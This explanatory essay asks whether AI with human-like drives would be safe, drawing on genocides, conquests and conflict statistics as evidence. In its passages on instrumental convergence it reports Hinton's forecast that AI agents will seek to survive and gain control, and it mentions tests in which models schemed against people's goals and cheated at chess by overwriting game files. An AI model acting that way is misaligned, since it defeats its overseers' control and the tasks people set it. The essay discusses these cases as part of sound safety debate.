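# Violence between human groups as evidence about AI with human-like motivations

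## What is the hope that human history is used to test?

Violence between human groups bears on whether people could live safely beside an artificial intelligence (AI) with motivations like their own. This question matters most for superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. People could not count on outwitting or overpowering such a system, so their safety would depend largely on what it was inclined to do. Several prominent researchers place some hope in AI having human-like motivations, such as sympathy, the wish for approval, loyalty, fear and ambition.

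People already have these drives, and they have lived beside one another for a long time. Much of that history is peaceful, but it also includes conquest, in which one group takes another's territory and rules or replaces its people by force, and ethnic displacement, the forced removal of an ethnic group from the land where it lives. At the extreme it includes genocide, which the 1948 Genocide Convention defines as acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The acts it lists are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group, imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly transferring children.

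### Forms of the hope

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, has worked out the hope in the most detail. He studies a type of AI that does not yet exist, which would learn the way the human brain does. Part of its program, the reward function, would score what happens to the AI, and the AI would come to want things that score well. Byrnes regards humans' innate drives as a reward function too, one that makes eating pleasant for a hungry person and, less directly, produces compassion and respect for norms. Programmers can choose what goes into an AI's reward function, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) proposes starting the search with human social instincts.

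This plan relies mainly on two instincts. The first, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward, makes it rewarding for a person to think that a friend is feeling pleasure and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. The second, Approval Reward, is the special case where the friend is thinking about that person. It grows into a wish to be liked and, later, into pride in being a certain sort of person. Byrnes thinks an AI would need both. In a superintelligence, sympathy alone might become a drive to produce as much pleasant feeling as possible, which could be satisfied by strapping everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Pride in honesty and respect for other people's wishes should counteract that drive.

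Humans also have two hostile counterparts to these drives. Schadenfreude Reward makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward makes people want to pick fights. Byrnes would leave both out of an AI, along with status-seeking and teenage angst.

His case for trying is modest. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he points out that at least a few humans turn out wise and kind, and he takes this as an "existence proof" that such a plan could work in principle. He also argues that if humans can build a system that leads to a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs presumably can too, and if humans can't, the prospects are poor whoever is in charge. The loss of any balance of power is near the top of his list of ways the plan could fail.

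*‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants companies to give their models a single drive, "maternal instincts". Speaking at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any smart AI agent will quickly acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, so people will fail if they try to stay in charge by force. Hinton knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He expected most AIs with a maternal instinct to keep it even if they could remove it, because they would not want people to die.

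Hinton was still making the case in October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, though with more doubt on that last point. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), which relays a report by the Spanish news agency EFE, he questioned whether developers could create a protective disposition that would survive in a system able to rewrite its own code. He also told a newspaper that without AIs that really care about people, "we're toast", but his overall estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity has fallen, from 10–20% in June 2025 to the 1% he gave in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026).

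Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, answered Hinton's 2025 proposal by calling it a simplified version of something he had advocated for years. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* summarises LeCun's version, "objective-driven AI", an architecture that would permit only actions that serve a given objective and respect a set of hardwired guardrails. These would include broad guardrails, such as empathy and subservience to humans, and narrow ones, such as a rule against swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun thinks of them as the machine equivalent of instincts. He notes that, as a side effect of parental instinct, humans and many other animals also protect and befriend helpless creatures of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. That supports the idea that care can cross a species boundary,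 but the example is mixed, since people who bottle-feed an orphaned lamb may well still eat lamb.

Unlike the others, who make proposals, the economist Robin Hanson makes a forecast. He expects AIs to turn out roughly human because they will take over jobs and social roles that humans shaped for humans, and because developers will design them to fit. He also expects the laws and social incentives that restrain people to restrain AIs. He thinks that fearing future AIs much more than future humans shows a prejudice against outsiders. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who describes this position in an essay on Hanson, thinks two parts of it need more argument. Training an AI to do a human job might not give it human values, and laws that protect people from violence may stop working once AIs hold most of the hard power.

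Hanson expects AI to resemble humans in general, with both good and bad drives, while Byrnes, Hinton and LeCun would select the drives they like. Human history is more direct evidence about the kind of AI Hanson expects, because the people in it had the full range of human drives.

### Why human-like drives look like a cure

Much of the appeal of these ideas comes from fear of the opposite, an AI with alien drives. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known writers to voice that fear, argue that human kindness is an accident of primate history in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

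They guess that human goodwill began with early humans' need to predict one another, above all to tell friends from traitors. Brains are hard to predict, but each person could use their own as a model because other people's worked much the same way. On this account, natural selection therefore produced an ability to imagine oneself in another's place. Imagining what others feel also makes people feel some of it themselves, so someone who sees a rock land on another person's toe winces. This shared feeling, together with the need for allies and the attachments of family and sexual love, led to a general goodwill that can extend to strangers.

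None of this has to happen in an AI. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's internal numbers during training until its outputs improve, does not begin with a human-like brain that it could reuse as a model of humans. The AI has to learn about people from scratch, as things unlike itself, and it can learn to predict their pain without feeling anything like a wince. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a robot arm, which works without blood. Hinton similarly called his Starmus talk "Making Alien Beings", and a month later he was still warning of "alien beings" in an interview with Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*.

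Yudkowsky and Soares do not recommend trying to make AI safe by giving it human sympathy. They think engineers are nowhere near being able to give an AI any chosen set of values reliably, and they reject the suggestion that one could raise an AI like a child, because human upbringing works on a human brain. Even if engineers could give an AI kindness, that might not make it safe. If an AI without human kindness would be dangerous, it follows only that kindness, or something with the same effect, is necessary for safety. It may not be sufficient, especially if it is human kindness, which comes with ambition and fear and which people can stop feeling.

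### The view that evolved drives are the danger

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that people fear AI because they project onto it a desire for power that only evolved creatures have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains that an organism must constantly rebuild itself, which takes resources that its rivals also need. Natural selection favoured organisms that took as much as they could and kept others away. This led to pecking orders in social animals and to competition for wealth, power and status in humans. Heylighen attributes the wars, coups and poisonings of history to the same instinct.

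On his account, a language model has nothing of the kind. It does not maintain itself, and it stops if the electricity fails. Users and developers select models for usefulness, which pushes the models towards pleasing people, even to the point of flattery. Human-like reasoning therefore does not bring a human-like desire for power with it. If he is right, copying all human motivations into an AI would give it a desire for power that it had lacked.

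The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reach a similar but more guarded conclusion in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a reply to Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will make the most influential AIs selfish. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring inherit the difference. Hendrycks holds that AI systems meet all three conditions. Boudry and Friederich answer that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Animal breeders also impose selection, and they can select for docility and obedience. Boudry and Friederich think AI development resembles breeding more than life in the wild, even in a ruthless market. They grant that AIs that went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, could pose a grave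 danger.

A weakness of this view is that an AI might seek survival and control without any evolved desire for them, because both are useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and it is the basis of Hinton's prediction about subgoals. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set the matter aside. Heylighen responds to it by arguing that no physical system could compute the best way to pursue a goal in the open world, because the possibilities multiply too fast. But a system does not need to find the best plan to notice that it cannot finish a task after someone switches it off. Rogelberg also mentions tests in which AI models schemed against people's objectives, and others in which they cheated at chess by overwriting the game's files. Those systems did not need an evolutionary history of rivalry to break rules in pursuit of a goal.

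So an AI without human ambition could still be dangerous, and Heylighen's account of war gives a reason to think that one with human ambition could be too. LeCun's position draws on both camps. Boudry and Friederich cite him among the optimists who see no reason for an AI to develop a drive for dominance, because AI did not evolve. He would also give AI empathy.

### The argument from history

The argument that uses human violence as evidence has five steps:

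1. All living humans share one evolved psychology, and sympathy is part of it.
2. Human groups have repeatedly conquered, expelled and exterminated other human groups.
3. So sharing an evolved psychology does not ensure peace.
4. An AI with human-like motivations would stand to humanity, at best, as one human group stands to another.
5. So human-like motivations would not by themselves make an AI safe.

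In step 1, "evolved psychology" means the motives and mental capacities that natural selection made typical of all humans, though individuals vary. Step 1 doesn't assume that people share opinions or a morality, so it is compatible with the wide differences in values between people and cultures that Yudkowsky and Soares stress.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps by counterexample. If a shared psychology guaranteed peace, no human group would ever have tried to exterminate another. A single clear case, such as the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, is enough to show that it doesn't. The inference requires only that the psychology people share allows one group to destroy another, not that humans have an instinct for war.

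Step 4 is an analogy, and most of the dispute is about it. It says "at best" because two human groups share more than their motives. They have the same kind of body, a childhood among people, and a similar lifespan and speed of thought. An AI might have none of these, and Byrnes himself warns that the same drives may produce different behaviour in such a different setting. Yet a supporter of selected drives can object that "at best" is too pessimistic. No human group has ever consisted entirely of people incapable of enjoying an enemy's pain, or regarded its neighbours as a mother regards her baby. An AI with both traits might treat humanity better than any nation has treated another. Step 4 is therefore strongest against Hanson's forecast of a general resemblance, and it needs further support against Byrnes and Hinton.

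The conclusion is also easy to overstate. "Human-like motivations do not ensure safety" is a different claim from "human-like motivations do not help", and both differ from "human-like motivations make things worse". A seat belt does not ensure that a driver survives a crash, and it helps all the same. Probabilities make the difference exact. Write P(safe | H) for the chance that people are safe beside an AI with human-like motivations, and P(safe | not H) for the chance that they are safe beside an AI without them:

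- Does not ensure: P(safe | H) is less than 1.
- Does not help: P(safe | H) is no greater than P(safe | not H).
- Makes things worse: P(safe | H) is less than P(safe | not H).

The five steps support only the first line. The other two lines compare two kinds of AI, and human history covers only one side of that comparison, because no society has lived beside a more capable mind that lacked human drives. Heylighen's view, if correct, would support the third line, but that support would come from his theory of where the desire for power originates, not from human history.

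The first line alone is a weak claim that many of the hopeful would accept. Byrnes's existence proof implies that the chance of a good outcome is above zero, and the counterexamples from history imply that it is below one. Both can be true, and together they still allow almost any probability. Narrowing the range requires knowing how often human groups have attacked one another and under what conditions they have refrained.

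## What have human groups done to one another, and how often?

Human groups have destroyed or expelled close relatives as well as strangers. The Māori tribes that invaded the Chatham Islands in 1835 shared recent ancestors with the people they enslaved. The ancestors of the Spanish and of the peoples they conquered in the Americas had lived apart for at least 15,000 years. In Rwanda in 1994 and in the Punjab in 1947, killers and victims had often grown up in the same villages. These are some of the worst episodes on record, so they show what people can do but not how often they do it.

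### The Chatham Islands, 1835

The Moriori are the indigenous people of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Moriori and Māori descend from the same Polynesian voyagers. Most archaeologists think the Moriori's ancestors came to the islands from New Zealand around 1500, which would mean the two peoples had lived apart for little more than three centuries.

The Moriori had a rule against killing, which they called Nunuku's Law. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua saw bloody fighting between one group of islanders and later arrivals, and banned murder and the eating of human flesh forever.

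In November and December 1835 a European ship, the *Rodney*, made two voyages from Wellington with about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama. They wanted land and had heard of the islands from Māori who had worked on sealing and whaling ships. The ship was overcrowded, and the passengers arrived very weak. Their Moriori hosts nursed them back to health.

Once the newcomers had made their intentions clear, about 1,000 Moriori men met at Te Awapātiki to decide how to respond. According to Te Ara, the younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders answered that Nunuku's Law was a covenant with their gods, and the council kept it. The invaders walked across the islands to claim them, killing people as they went, as was their custom when taking land. According to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*, they killed between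 a fifth and a sixth of all Moriori, which fits the usual figure of about 300. They enslaved the rest. Moriori were later proud that they had not killed any Māori.

Most of the deaths came later. Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, when a magistrate proclaimed the slaves free. Captors killed some, others died of what Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair, and many died of diseases that Europeans had brought. Influenza and measles killed Māori on the islands too, so the invaders did not cause every death. In 1862 only 101 Moriori remained. In 1870 a court awarded 97.3% of the land to Ngāti Mutunga, although by then almost all the Māori had gone home to Taranaki, on the North Island. The Moriori community survived, although many New Zealanders believed that the last Moriori died in 1933. National Indigenous Times' *Pacific cultures* reports that the community signed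 a settlement with the Crown in February 2020.

Many wars begin with fear or a grievance, but neither explains the invasion of the Moriori well, since they had not attacked anyone and had cared for the people who went on to enslave them. The invaders presumably had the usual human capacity for sympathy and gratitude, but it did not stop them. The case is weaker evidence about whether non-violence was a mistake, because the invaders had muskets and the Moriori might have lost a battle too.

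### The Spanish conquest of the Americas

Christopher Columbus reached the Caribbean in 1492. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 and took the Aztec capital two years later, with the help of many thousands of indigenous allies who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca empire. Spain went on to rule most of the land from Mexico to Chile. The conquerors wanted labour and tribute more than empty land, so they generally kept the survivors alive and put them to work in mines and on estates.

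Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) made the best-known recent estimate of the death toll in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*. They were studying whether so many farmers had died that forest regrowing on their fields lowered the carbon dioxide in the air, so they needed to know how many people had lived in the Americas in 1492. There was no census, so they collected 119 published estimates for different regions and added them together in every possible combination. This gave a population of 60.5 million, with the middle half of the combinations falling between 44.8 and 78.2 million. By 1600 about 6 million people were left, which means 54.5 million had died, or 90% of the population, in little over a century.

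This figure is uncertain. Published population estimates for the island of Hispaniola alone run from 60,000 to 8 million, and Koch and colleagues included every study without judging its quality. Their total is therefore a summary of scholarly opinion, not a direct measurement. The collapse was still very likely enormous, because better-studied regions such as central Mexico and Peru also lost around 90%.

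Disease caused most of the deaths. The people infected had no immunity to smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases from Europe and Africa, which often spread ahead of the Europeans. A single smallpox epidemic in 1520 killed an estimated 30–50% of the people of Mexico. Koch and colleagues count at least eight major diseases and point out that a 30% death rate for each would be enough to explain the whole loss. If each epidemic leaves 70% alive, eight in a row leave 0.7⁸ of the population, or about 6%.

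Yet the conquest probably made the epidemics deadlier. War, slavery and forced relocation weakened people, crops failed because too few healthy workers were left to tend them, and the sick had nobody to nurse them. Koch and colleagues do not estimate how many deaths were due to disease and how many to the conquerors, and the evidence probably would not allow it. Even if violence and forced labour caused only one death in twenty, they would have killed about 2.7 million people. The forced labour is much better evidence about Spanish motives than the remaining deaths are, because the conquerors chose to impose it, whereas nobody in the sixteenth century understood how the infections spread.

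### Rwanda, 1994

Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda spoke the same language, Kinyarwanda. Most were Christians, mainly Catholics, and they lived side by side on the same hills and often intermarried. People could not reliably tell Hutu from Tutsi by appearance. At roadblocks the killers checked identity cards, on which Belgian colonial officials had begun to record ethnicity in the 1930s.

On 6 April 1994 unknown attackers shot down a plane carrying Juvénal Habyarimana, Rwanda's Hutu president. His government had been fighting the Rwandan Patriotic Front, a mainly Tutsi rebel army, since 1990. Within hours soldiers and militiamen began to kill opposition politicians, many of them Hutu, and soon they were killing Tutsi of every age across the country. Thousands of Tutsi took shelter in churches and schools, where their attackers could surround them. Local officials organised much of the killing, and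 many ordinary residents joined in, often attacking people they knew by name. The killing ended in July, after about 100 days, when the Patriotic Front defeated the government's army.

Estimates of the death toll in the Rwandan genocide vary widely. Alison Des Forges, who led the Human Rights Watch investigation *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999), concluded that at least 500,000 people were murdered, including about three quarters of the Tutsi population. The United Nations has generally used a figure of 800,000, and the Rwandan government counts more than a million. Even the lowest of these estimates averages 5,000 deaths a day. Much of the disagreement is about how many Tutsi lived in Rwanda before the genocide. The 1991 census counted roughly 600,000, but some researchers suspect that officials, or Tutsi who feared discrimination, kept the number down.

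The Rwandan Patriotic Front, which was mostly Tutsi, also killed civilians, probably tens of thousands. About two million people, mostly Hutu, fled to neighbouring countries. The two sides were not equivalent, because only one was trying to destroy a whole group. Still, members of the group that suffered most did not always show restraint towards the other.

The Rwandan genocide is an especially strong counterexample to the idea that a shared psychology ensures peace, because Hutu and Tutsi had been in very close contact. The Spanish conquests are a weaker counterexample, because a defender of that idea could say that the Spanish did not understand the people they conquered and would have been kinder with more contact.

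### The partition of India, 1947

In August 1947 Britain gave up its Indian empire and divided it into Hindu-majority India and Muslim-majority Pakistan. The new border ran through two mixed provinces, Punjab and Bengal. Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs in Punjab had lived in the same towns and villages for generations and spoke the same language. The British lawyer Cyril Radcliffe drew the border in about five weeks, and the authorities published it two days after independence.

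The killing started before India and Pakistan became independent. Riots in Calcutta in August 1946 left about 4,000 dead, and in March 1947 Muslim crowds attacked Sikh and Hindu villages around Rawalpindi. After independence, armed bands on both sides of the border burned villages and attacked columns of people walking to the other country. They stopped refugee trains and murdered the passengers. Estimates of the dead run from about 200,000 to 2 million. The two governments' estimates add up to about 83,000 women abducted by men of the other community.

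In 2008, the economists Prashant Bharadwaj, Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian used the censuses of 1931 and 1951 to estimate that 17.9 million people had left home and 14.5 million had arrived in their new country by 1951. That leaves 3.4 million missing. Some of them had died, but others may have moved elsewhere or been missed by the censuses, so this is not a death toll.

Unlike the other three cases, the violence of the partition was nearly symmetrical. Each community attacked where it was stronger, so it was often both attacker and victim within a few days and a short distance. The attackers usually aimed to drive people out, and most of those driven out survived and settled on the other side of the new border. Hardly any Hindus or Sikhs remained in the western Punjab, and hardly any Muslims remained in the eastern Punjab. It was the largest ethnic displacement ever seen in so short a time, and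 it happened even though the leaders of both new countries had appealed for calm.

### How rare ethnic violence is

Studying only violent cases makes violence between groups look more widespread than it is. This would be true even of India in 1947, when the worst killing took place in the Punjab and a few other regions had serious outbreaks, but much of the south stayed quiet. The 1951 census found about 35 million Muslims still living in India.

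A fair estimate of how often groups fight has to count the groups that could have fought and didn't. Fearon and Laitin (1996), in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, compared the ethnic violence that broke out in Africa from 1960 to 1979 with the number of opportunities for it, roughly the number of pairs of ethnic groups that might have clashed. They found about one outbreak a year for every 2,000 opportunities, or 0.05%, although many journalists of the time described Africa as a continent of tribal hatreds. Rebellions by ethnic groups and attempts to join a neighbouring state were also rare, at well under 1% of the possible cases. They concluded that peace and even cooperation are "far more common than is large-scale violence". They give much of the credit to formal and informal institutions that stop a quarrel between two individuals from becoming a quarrel between their groups.

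This is the best single correction to the four cases above, but a great many people can die even when outbreaks are rare. The same 20 years in Africa included two events that each add very little to a count of outbreaks. Perhaps a million or more people died in the Nigerian civil war, mostly of hunger, and a Tutsi-led army killed 100,000 Hutu or more in the massacres of 1972 in Burundi.

The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity. The 193 members of the UN form 18,528 possible pairs, and eight conflicts between states were active in 2025. That is about one for every 2,300 pairs, close to Fearon and Laitin's figure. But many of those pairs, such as Paraguay and Mongolia, had no realistic prospect of fighting. Only a little over 300 pairs of countries share a land border, and measured against those the rate is closer to one in 40, about 60 times as high. This second figure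 is rough because some enemies, such as Iran and Israel, are not neighbours.

A risk of violence that looks negligible over one year can be serious over a longer period. If a pair of groups has a chance *p* of violence in any one year, the chance of at least one outbreak in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 2,000, a pair has about a 5% chance of an outbreak in a century, and a group with five neighbours has about a 22% chance of fighting at least one of them in that time. These estimates assume that the risk stays the same and that years and neighbours are independent, which is not quite true, since violence tends to return to the same places.

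Fearon and Laitin's finding shows that most groups live in peace most of the time, which rules out the bleakest reading of history, that any two groups are always close to war. But most of the pairs they counted shared a government and had some ability to fight back. The Moriori had no government over both sides to appeal to, and they had given up fighting back.

### Deaths and displacement today

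The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden keeps the most widely used count of deaths in organised violence. It separates fighting that involves at least one government from fighting between other armed groups, such as drug cartels. It also has a category for "one-sided violence", meaning deliberate attacks on civilians by a government or an organised group. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

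| | 2025 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in organised violence | about 244,600 | second-highest total since 1994 |
| Conflicts involving a state | 65 | most since records began in 1946 |
| Conflicts between states | 8 | 2 in 2023 |
| Deaths in the Russia–Ukraine war | at least 94,700 | about 62% of all battle-related deaths |
| Deaths in one-sided violence | about 76,500 | up more than 400% on 2024 |
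| Deaths in fighting between non-state groups | about 14,500 | lowest since 2013 |

These totals are provisional. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a paper from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, puts the total at more than 255,000 deaths, using UCDP's data. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, either total is roughly 3 deaths per 100,000 people.

UCDP attributes the jump in one-sided violence mainly to the fall of El Fasher, a city in the Darfur region of western Sudan. Sudan's army and a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have been at war since April 2023. The RSF, fighting alongside Arab militias, besieged El Fasher for about 18 months and took it in late October 2025. Most of the people there were non-Arab, mainly Zaghawa in the city and Fur in the surrounding camps.

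The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) interviewed 320 victims and witnesses and checked 25 videos. It found that the RSF had cut off food, water and medicine and had built more than 31 kilometres of earth walls that stopped people from leaving. When the city fell, fighters shot people in their homes, at the university, in hospitals and on the roads out. They asked captives which tribe they belonged to. One Zaghawa woman avoided rape by speaking the Arab dialect and pretending to be an Arab. The groups are much alike, as nearly everyone in Darfur is Muslim and many people speak Arabic. Survivors also remembered fighters promising to exterminate them as the RSF had done to the Masalit, another non-Arab people, whom it attacked in 2023.

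The mission found evidence of at least three of the five acts in the Genocide Convention: killing, serious harm and destructive living conditions. Intent is usually harder to prove. The mission judged that genocidal intent was "the only reasonable inference" from the pattern of the attacks and from what the fighters said. But it is an investigating body, not a court, and its conclusion is worded more cautiously, as "indications pointing to genocide".

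Nobody knows how many people died in El Fasher. The UN's figure is more than 6,000 in the first three days. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs a Yale laboratory that studies satellite images of war zones, told a committee of the British parliament that the toll for October and November may have reached 60,000 (*Written Testimony*, 2026). He based this on reports from people on the ground, UN figures, Sudanese journalism and more than 150 apparent piles of bodies. UCDP's totals also suggest that the true number is well above 6,000. If one-sided deaths rose by more than 400% to 76,500, they rose by more than 61,000, and 6,000 deaths could not be the main cause of that increase. According to the mission's report, only about 100,000 of the city's estimated 260,000 people are known to have fled, and visitors afterwards found a "ghost town". Some of the missing may be in detention or have escaped unrecorded.

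In July 2026 the mission warned that the RSF was using the same methods around another city, El Obeid, which it had encircled. According to the UN News report in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), the whole war has left at least 59,000 people dead and 14 million displaced. That minimum is lower than Raymond's estimate for one city, which shows how few of the killings anyone has been able to count. A further report, which allAfrica covered in September, found reasonable grounds to believe that both the army and the RSF had broken the laws of war with their drone attacks, and that some of these attacks were war crimes. The mission wants the UN to extend its arms embargo from Darfur to the whole country. Sudan's government objects to any suggestion that the two sides are equivalent.

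Displacement affects far more people than killing does. At the end of 2025, 117.8 million people were living in forced displacement, either within their own country or abroad, according to *10 things to know about the Global Trends* (2026) by UNHCR, the UN's refugee agency. UNHCR's full report, *Global Trends* (2026), gives this as one person in every 70. Sudan alone had 9.1 million people displaced inside its borders and 2.8 million refugees abroad. Not all of this is ethnic displacement in the strict sense, because many people flee shelling or hunger without anyone having singled out their group.

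The worldwide number of displaced people fell in 2025 for the first time in a decade because 14.7 million people went home, but many of them had little choice. About 2.9 million Afghans returned, most of them involuntarily, after their host countries changed their policies. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, nearly 3.6 million people went back to their home areas because camps around the city of Goma had to close after a rebel group, M23, took control. The total may therefore fall even when refugees are forced to return to dangerous homes.

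### Has war declined?

The best-known case for a decline is the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which argues that nearly every kind of violence has become less common over the long run. For war, he relies mostly on deaths as a share of population. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he reported that annual battle deaths per 100,000 people fell from nearly 300 during the Second World War to nearly 30 during the Korean War, to single digits in the 1970s and 1980s, and to less than 1 in the early twenty-first century. He also stresses that the great powers have not fought one another directly since the 1950s, a period he and many historians call the Long Peace.

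If the 94,700 deaths in the war between Russia and Ukraine were 62% of all battle-related deaths in 2025, the total was about 153,000, or around 1.9 per 100,000 people. That rate is clearly higher than in the early 2000s but still a small fraction of the rate in 1950.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought Pinker was measuring the wrong thing. Deaths per head of world population show how likely a randomly chosen person is to die in war, not how ready people are to start one. If the population of a peaceful country doubles, the world's death rate from war falls, although nobody has become less warlike. In *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller therefore counted how often states used force against each other, relative to the number of pairs that could plausibly have done so. Fearon and Laitin made much the same correction for ethnic groups. Braumoeller found no general decline over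 the past two centuries. The rate rose during the Cold War and fell after it ended. He also didn't find that wars had become less likely to grow into very deadly ones.

Pinker's measure is useful for estimating a person's odds of dying in a war, but Braumoeller's deserves more weight in judging whether human beings have become more peaceful toward their neighbours.

In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the Long Peace since 1945 could be luck. Using the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, he built a model in which new wars begin at a constant average rate and the size of each is a random draw from one fixed distribution. The years since 1945 were not unusual compared with what this model produces by chance. He estimated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically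 significant evidence of a change.

This result is compatible with a decline in war, although people sometimes cite it as proof that there has been none. Big wars are so rare that a real decline could easily go undetected for a century. Clauset's data also leave out civil wars, which account for many of the conflicts since 1945. He does show that 70 quiet years are weak evidence that the danger has passed.

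Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who study extreme risks, reached an even less comforting conclusion in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016). Working from a list of conflicts over the past 2,000 years, they found that the death tolls roughly follow a power law. The chance that a conflict kills more than *x* people is then

P(deaths > *x*) = (*x* / *m*)^(−α),

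where *m* is the smallest conflict on the list and α determines how quickly larger ones become rarer. Suppose that α is 0.5. Conflicts that are 100 times as deadly are then only 10 times as rare. Human height is nothing like this, since nobody is 100 times as tall as anyone else.

When α is 1 or less, as Cirillo and Taleb estimate for war, the average of such a distribution is infinite, and the observed average never settles down as more data are added. Because a war cannot kill more people than exist, they built that limit into their calculation. This gave a finite average, but one considerably larger than the average of the wars that have actually happened. Most stretches of history don't include the worst possible events, so an average taken from them is usually too low. They also found no trend in the gaps between the largest conflicts. The typical gap was more than a century, so the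 time since 1945 is not remarkable. Their weak point is the data. Ancient chroniclers often invented death tolls, and although Cirillo and Taleb tested how much such errors would matter, testing cannot recover wars that nobody recorded.

Pinker had discussed power laws in his own book and never claimed that another world war was impossible, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence*, a more recent essay by a social scientist who has published two papers on the subject, rejects Pinker's very high estimates for prehistoric war but accepts much of what he says about modern states. It gives an average of 18.8 conflict deaths a year per 100,000 people between 1400 and 2000. The rate swung between about 1 and almost 200, and the largest fall came after 1950. The essay grants that, with such wide swings and poor data, reasonable critics can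 doubt any decline before 1950.

By this measure, 2025 was much less deadly than an average year since 1400, with about 3 deaths per 100,000, although the two counts do not cover exactly the same things. It also had the most state conflicts of any year since 1946, but that record needs the same kind of correction that Braumoeller applied to Pinker, because there are now more states that could fight. The UN had 51 members when it was founded, which makes 1,275 possible pairs, less than a tenth of today's number. With more pairs there are more chances for conflict, so a record number of conflicts does not mean that the average pair has become more hostile.

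## Is killing between groups part of evolved human psychology?

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and lived only by hunting and gathering until about 12,000 years ago. Almost all the wars and massacres of recent centuries involved farmers, empires or modern states, so they can't show how old killing between groups is. If people regularly killed members of other groups when everyone lived by hunting and gathering, natural selection may have given all humans motives for doing so. An AI with human motivations would then have those motives too, unless its designers found a way to leave them out. If war instead began only after people settled down and had property to defend, human motives might be harmless in a different setting.

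Step 1 of the argument from history is that people share an evolved psychology that includes sympathy. The debate about the origins of war is over whether this psychology also includes hostility to other groups.

### Deep roots and shallow roots

Anthropologists call the two main positions "deep roots" and "shallow roots". The answer depends partly on what counts as war. If war requires officers and fortresses, it is certainly recent. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki, 2024) defines war more broadly, as members of one group acting together to attack and kill members of another. This definition can also apply to animals, and it includes three men who ambush and kill a stranger from the next valley.

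On the deep-roots view, people who took part in such killings left more descendants on average, so natural selection favoured the mental traits that made people good at them. Luke Glowacki, an anthropologist at Boston University, argues that raids could have shaped human evolution without being common. Predators can likewise shape the evolution of a species even if they seldom catch any of its members.

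The primatologist Richard Wrangham, the best-known defender of this view, argues that humans and chimpanzees inherited group killing from a common ancestor, and that it benefits the attackers when they greatly outnumber the victim. The historian Azar Gat declared in 2012 that "Hobbes was right, and Rousseau was wrong". Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government live in a state of war, while Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that they were peaceful until society corrupted them. *The prehistory of violence and war* (Rutar, 2023) quotes Gat's claim and disputes it.

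*The evolutionary anthropology of war*, by Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham, argues that war results from several evolved mechanisms working together rather than from a single instinct. These mechanisms include xenophobia and parochial altruism, which is a willingness to make sacrifices for one's own group combined with hostility towards other groups.

On the shallow-roots view, war is a by-product of other human traits and appeared when people began to live in larger, more crowded and less equal societies. Its leading defender, the anthropologist Douglas Fry, argues that early foragers were too thinly spread to gather a war party, had no chiefs to lead one, and owned little worth stealing. He also points to foraging peoples who had no war in the twentieth century. Fry accepts that foragers sometimes killed people, but argues that most of these killings were not war. In *War Before History*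 (2008), the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson similarly argues that war emerged from a "warless background". He adds that most archaeologists take a position in between, since they see no evidence of war among many early peoples but will not say there was a time before war.

### The oldest evidence

Some of the oldest good evidence of fighting between groups comes from Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in the Nile Valley in northern Sudan that is at least 13,400 years old and older than farming. Crevecoeur, Dias-Meirinho and colleagues examined the remains of 61 people under a microscope and found healed or unhealed injuries on 41 (*New insights on interpersonal violence in the Late Pleistocene*, 2021). Arrows or spears had hit at least 25, including a child of about four.

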